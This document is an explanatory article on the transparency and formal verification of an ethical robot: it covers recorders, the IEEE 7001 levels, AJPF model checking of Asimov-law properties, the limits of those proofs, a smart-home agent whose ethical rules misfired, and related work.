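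Bremner and colleagues also pointed to a transparency standard that the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, was then drafting. The IEEE's board approved the standard, IEEE 7001, in December 2021, and the IEEE published it the following March (IEEE, 2022). Winfield chaired the working group.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. Dennis was one of the co-authors. The draft requires information about a system's behaviour to be honest, relevant to the causes of that behaviour and meaningful to the person who receives it. Because people need different things, it sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The levels for accident investigators are cumulative. For robots, they are roughly as follows:

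1. The robot has a device that records the situation around it and can play it back.
2. It keeps a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs.
3. The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions.
4. The log also includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers provide tools that help investigators visualise the log.

The 2019 recorder logs reasons, which is the most distinctive requirement of level 4, but it would probably not qualify for that level. Bremner and colleagues do not list actuator outputs among the logged data, and there was no general standard for robot recorders at the time. The robot also does not meet level 3 for users, which requires a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?", because somebody has to work out the answer from the log.

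The working group debated whether a log is enough. An explanation puts the facts in context, but one generated by the system is also the system's own interpretation and may be biased or wrong. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

According to Robohub's *a draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022), the RoboTIPS research project first built and tested recorders for several robots, including the e-puck. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then published a draft standard for comment in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). In their design, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. They note that a robot would break this rule if it used its own log to answer "why" questions. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

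The draft has fields for motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, user commands and decisions. A decision has a numerical code and, optionally, a reason in words. One example records a wheeled robot's left turn with the reason "obstacle detected". The 2019 log also covers the options the robot rejected and what it expected to happen under each. The draft has no standard fields for these, though manufacturers can define their own. The decision field is optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft without logging any decisions.

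RoboTIPS also tested recorders with people who had not built the robots. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) had said that how to design and test a recorder for accident investigations was an open research question. They planned to stage a mock accident and give outside investigators the log and the witnesses' accounts. RoboTIPS did this in July 2022 with a Pepper care robot and five volunteer actors. An accident expert and a robot safety expert investigated, and they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. In June 2023, investigators used a log and witness testimony to find out why a toy robot dog had misbehaved, and the causes included a software virus.

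These exercises tested how useful a recorder is to an investigation, but the published accounts do not mention any robot with an ethical layer. The Pepper, for example, followed a predefined behaviour. Nobody in the exercises had to interpret a BDI agent's beliefs and comparisons.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, describes another exercise, from February 2024. In the scenario, a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Later, when the worker is alone, a box drops on his face. The recorder logged 12 values a second, and all of them fell to zero when the second accident happened, so the two investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They could not tell whether the worker had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle,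 but a fault had kept the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors. The investigators also found the log hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert on their team.

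## What was formally proved about the robot's choices

Bremner and colleagues wanted assurance in advance that the ethical robot would rank its tasks correctly, including in situations that no trial would produce. Logs could be used to explain a choice only after the robot had made it, so they also model checked the rules that select a task. They used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which adapts a model checker for Java programs to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents.

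The 2015 proof applied only to a version of the e-puck's program rewritten by hand, so in 2019 the team wrote software to translate the robot's own rules automatically.

### From Python rules to a searchable model

The translator reads the BDIPython agent and builds a matching agent from Java data structures. It turns the dictionary of beliefs into logical statements, and each rule into a guard and a list of actions. A Java version of the reasoning cycle then runs this agent. The translator also works on other BDIPython programs written in a restricted style. The body of a rule must be a sequence of steps with no loops or branches. A guard can contain only tests of beliefs and goals, and comparison functions built from if-statements.

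On the real robot, Python code compares two predicted distances to determine which task is safer for the proxy human. The model leaves out the distances, and the verification environment supplies one of three results: task 1 is safer, task 2 is safer, or they tie. Replacing an unlimited range of distances with three results keeps the search finite.

AJPF tries every combination of answers the environment could supply, however unlikely, so the result does not depend on any theory of how people move. In one run, the environment might supply the belief that the proxy human is close to danger, a tie on the proxy human's safety, and a win for task 2 on distance from the ordered destination. The agent selects task 2, and AJPF checks whether the stated property holds. It then goes back to the last point where the environment could have supplied a different answer, changes that answer and continues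 from there. It also turns back whenever it reaches a state it has already examined.

### One property for each law

The team checked the rules that apply when the proxy human has given an order, with the added rules 4a and 4b included. They wrote one property for each of Asimov's laws. Whenever the agent selects task 1, the following must be true:

- **First Law:** task 2 is not better than task 1 for the proxy human's safety.
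- **Second Law:** if task 2 is better for obeying the order, task 1 is better for the proxy human's safety.
- **Third Law:** if task 2 is better for the ethical robot's own safety, task 1 is better for the proxy human's safety or for obeying the order.

"Better" here takes account of the thresholds. Let H(t₁, t₂) mean that task t₁ is better than t₂ for the proxy human's safety, and let O and R mean the same for obedience and for the robot's safety. With □ for "always", the properties are:

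1. □(selected(t₁) → ¬H(t₂, t₁))
2. □((selected(t₁) ∧ O(t₂, t₁)) → H(t₁, t₂))
3. □((selected(t₁) ∧ R(t₂, t₁)) → (H(t₁, t₂) ∨ O(t₁, t₂)))

These formulas follow the paper's prose. The accepted manuscript mistakenly swaps the two tasks in the First Law formula, and the human's safety with the robot's safety in the Third Law formula. As printed, the First Law formula would fail whenever the robot chose a task because it was safer for the proxy human. The Third Law formula could never fail, because it would apply only to a choice that the ranking rule excludes. Bremner and colleagues deposited the files needed to repeat the verification in a public archive at the University of Liverpool.

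Together, the three properties mean that no alternative task does better than the selected one on the three laws, taken in order. They do not cover waiting time or walking distance, so a program that mixed up rules 4a and 4b would still satisfy them.

### Seconds for two tasks, days for three

All three properties held for two tasks. With three tasks, the team stopped the first attempt after a week because the model had grown too large, but they succeeded after adding assumptions about how tasks can be ordered. The table gives the times on a four-core iMac with 8 GB of memory.

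| | Two tasks | Three tasks, with added assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| First Law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second Law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third Law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

A rough count of the inputs shows why the first attempt failed. The count is not in the paper, but it follows from the choices described there. For each pair of tasks, the environment can give three answers on each of the three laws, two on walking distance and two on waiting time, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. The proxy human may or may not be close to danger, which doubles the total:

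- two tasks (one pair): 108 × 2 = 216
- three tasks (three pairs): 108³ × 2 = 2,519,424
- five tasks (ten pairs): 108¹⁰ × 2, or about 4 × 10²⁰

### When no task wins

An agent that never selected anything would satisfy all three properties, because each applies only once the agent has made a selection. The team therefore also tried to prove that the agent always eventually selects a task, but AJPF quickly found a counterexample.

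The unrestricted environment sets the result of each comparison separately, so the results can contradict one another. Task 1 may beat task 2, task 2 beat task 3, and task 3 beat task 1. No task then beats all the others, so BDIPython selects none. This happens in exactly a quarter of the three-task combinations counted above, because the three comparisons can turn out in eight equally common ways and two of those are loops.

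Real distances cannot form a loop like this, so the counterexample was a false alarm. To exclude such cases, Bremner and colleagues restricted the environment by assuming that comparisons on each single measure are transitive, so if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, then task 1 beats task 3. They also assumed that the overall ranking is transitive and antisymmetric (two different tasks cannot each beat the other). Under these assumptions, AJPF confirmed in about three days that the agent always selects a task.

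That confirmation depends heavily on the assumption about the overall ranking. Every pair of tasks has a winner, so if there are no loops, one task must come out on top. The result therefore rests on hand proofs, which Bremner and colleagues call informal and give in their supplementary material, that use ordinary facts about distances and times to show that the overall ranking is transitive and antisymmetric. A quicter argument is that, once the thresholds have been applied, the layer compares two lists of numbers item by item, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter, and an ordering of that kind cannot loop.

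The hand proofs also assume that no two tasks have exactly the same value on any measure. Otherwise, the two leading tasks could tie on every comparison, and the agent would select nothing. Bremner and colleagues leave removing this assumption to future work.

Engineers can also check assumptions while a robot is running. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which engineers write an assumption once, and software converts it into both a restricted environment for AJPF and a monitor for the working robot. If the monitor detects a violation, the proof no longer applies to the robot's situation, and the robot can react. The team does not report fitting such a monitor to the Nao. *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 textbook by Dennis and Fisher, devotes a chapter to the technique. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites studies that used run-time verification on a system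 for grasping space debris and on ARIAC, a robotics competition.

### Three tasks or five?

AJPF never checked a choice among as many tasks as the robot ranked when someone was in danger. It checked choices among three tasks, which Bremner and colleagues argue is enough because the planner generates three. In the rescue trials the layer ranked five, because the controller had already proposed A and B.

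The ordering assumptions would not make the same method practical for five tasks. Even if no tasks ever tied, five tasks could be ranked in 120 different orders on each of the five measures. That gives 120⁵ × 2, or about 50 billion, combinations, compared with 6⁵ × 2 = 15,552 for three tasks.

The gap matters less than it may appear from these numbers, because the properties compare only two tasks at a time. The rule selects a task only if it beats every rival, so no rival can beat the selected task on the laws taken in order, whether there are two rivals or four. The hand proofs also hold for any number of tasks. For five tasks, there is no mechanical check that the program follows this reasoning, for example that it compares the winner with all four rivals. A mistake there seems unlikely, since the same library code handles lists of any length, but an exhaustive search can find even unlikely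 mistakes.

### What the proof leaves out

AJPF checked a model of the rules, while the Nao ran the Python code. Python has no official mathematical definition of what its programs mean, so the team had to define how a BDIPython agent behaves, and the proof depends on that definition and on the translator. They recommend building a model checker that works directly on Python, or running BDIPython in Jython, a version of Python that runs on Java. AJPF is slow because its underlying tool was designed to check executable code, and the team admits that their arrangement kept this slowness without providing a proof about the code the robot runs.

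The Python functions that compare distances are also outside the model. If a programmer typed "less than" instead of "greater than" in the function for the proxy human's safety, the robot would prefer tasks that left the proxy human nearer to danger, and AJPF would still confirm all three properties. This mistake is realistic, since the manuscript's formal definition has the inequalities reversed. The Nao trials would have exposed it immediately, so they complement the proof. Neither the trials nor the proof would prevent someone from later setting a threshold to zero.

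The model also excludes the simulation. If the simulation wrongly predicts that the proxy human will stop walking, the layer can rank the tasks correctly and still choose a rescue that fails.

The properties also do not cover the rule that calls the planner. If that rule never ran, the robot would choose the better of A and B, even when neither would keep the proxy human safe, and the properties would still hold. AJPF's result therefore supports the claim that the layer's ranking is verifiable, but does not show whether the layer is proactive when it needs to be.

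No trial used exactly the set of rules that AJPF checked, because none combined a human order with rules 4a and 4b. The logic also applies to cases without an order, because when all the tasks tie on obedience, the effect is the same as skipping that step.

### A smart home that would not evacuate

Even a perfect proof about the running code would not show whether its rules were the right ones. Dennis and Fisher (2024) write in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that the check in the Nao work confirmed that the program followed the chosen ethical preferences, but "did **not** validate" whether those preferences matched the values of the people concerned.

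One possible response is to show those people the rules and ask for their approval. Dennis and Fisher doubt that this is enough, because of a problem in their own work. With collaborators, they had programmed an agent to run a smart home according to the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one.

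The agent could turn on the lights and try to evacuate the house. The programmers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lighting uses resources. In a fire at night, doing both would have a total value of +9. But people could not see to leave without the lights, so the lights were a means to saving everyone. The principle forbids using a means with even a small negative value, so the agent did not evacuate the house.

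Each line of this program looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it without noticing the problem. The programmers could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a separate consequence of having the lights on. It would still count against having them on, but it would no longer be a step in people's escape.

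They conclude that developers need to prove two kinds of property. The first shows that a program applies its ethical theory correctly, usually by showing that it always chooses the least bad option. The second tests the theory itself in situations where people agree on the answer, for instance by checking that the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night. The three Nao properties are all of the first kind. A property of the second kind might be that the robot never walks to B while the proxy human is heading for A and a safe interception is possible. To check that, the model would have to identify each task instead of only comparing anonymous tasks.

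### Was it the first verified ethical robot?

Bremner and colleagues' claim to be first needs some qualification. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster had already verified that an unmanned aircraft's agent chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs.

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, explains the design. The agent normally follows plans that its designers have already checked against the rules of the air. If it has no plan or its plan is not working, it requests new ones from a planner, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate. It compares the plans' worst violations first and, if those are equally serious, chooses the plan with fewer of them. It does not consider how badly a plan violates a concern.

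In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. The agent turns left, which may damage the aircraft and the runway lights. Turning right may damage the aircraft and hit a member of staff, and going straight on may hit an aircraft with people aboard.

Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, lists three ways the group checked the aircraft. In the first, they tried anonymous plans with every combination of violations, much as the Nao check later used anonymous tasks. In the second, they took a fixed set of plans and varied which were available, and in the third, they varied which plans succeeded. With a fixed set of landing sites, for example, they confirmed that the aircraft would land on a road only if it had no empty field to land in. They therefore checked the aircraft's rules against specific scenarios, which they did not do for the Nao.

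The aircraft was hypothetical, however. The group wrote its agent in Ethan, a language they made for the purpose, and the prototype's planner returned ready-made answers for each scenario. Bremner and colleagues make this comparison themselves and point out that their own rules came from an existing system in a widely used language. Their claim to be first is fair if it means they were the first to extract and verify the ethical rules of a physical robot, but theirs was not the first formal verification of machine ethics.

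### Later work

Other researchers have since used different formal tools. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) represents ethical decisions that involve risk as Petri nets, which are diagrams with a precise mathematical meaning that show how a system moves between states. It aims to validate a model's ethics as well as verify its logic. It also describes another group's proposed "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match an ethicist's. This kind of test addresses the question that the Nao check left open, though the result depends on which ethicist and dilemmas are chosen.

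*Formal Raising* (2026) discusses two recent approaches based on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Priya and Rao combine deontic logic with statements about time to specify and verify properties such as fairness and explainability. Ghosh and Smith use it to classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then model check the drone's behaviour, including in changing surroundings and with several agents. *Formal Raising* proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, whereas the 2019 team applied it to a finished set of rules.
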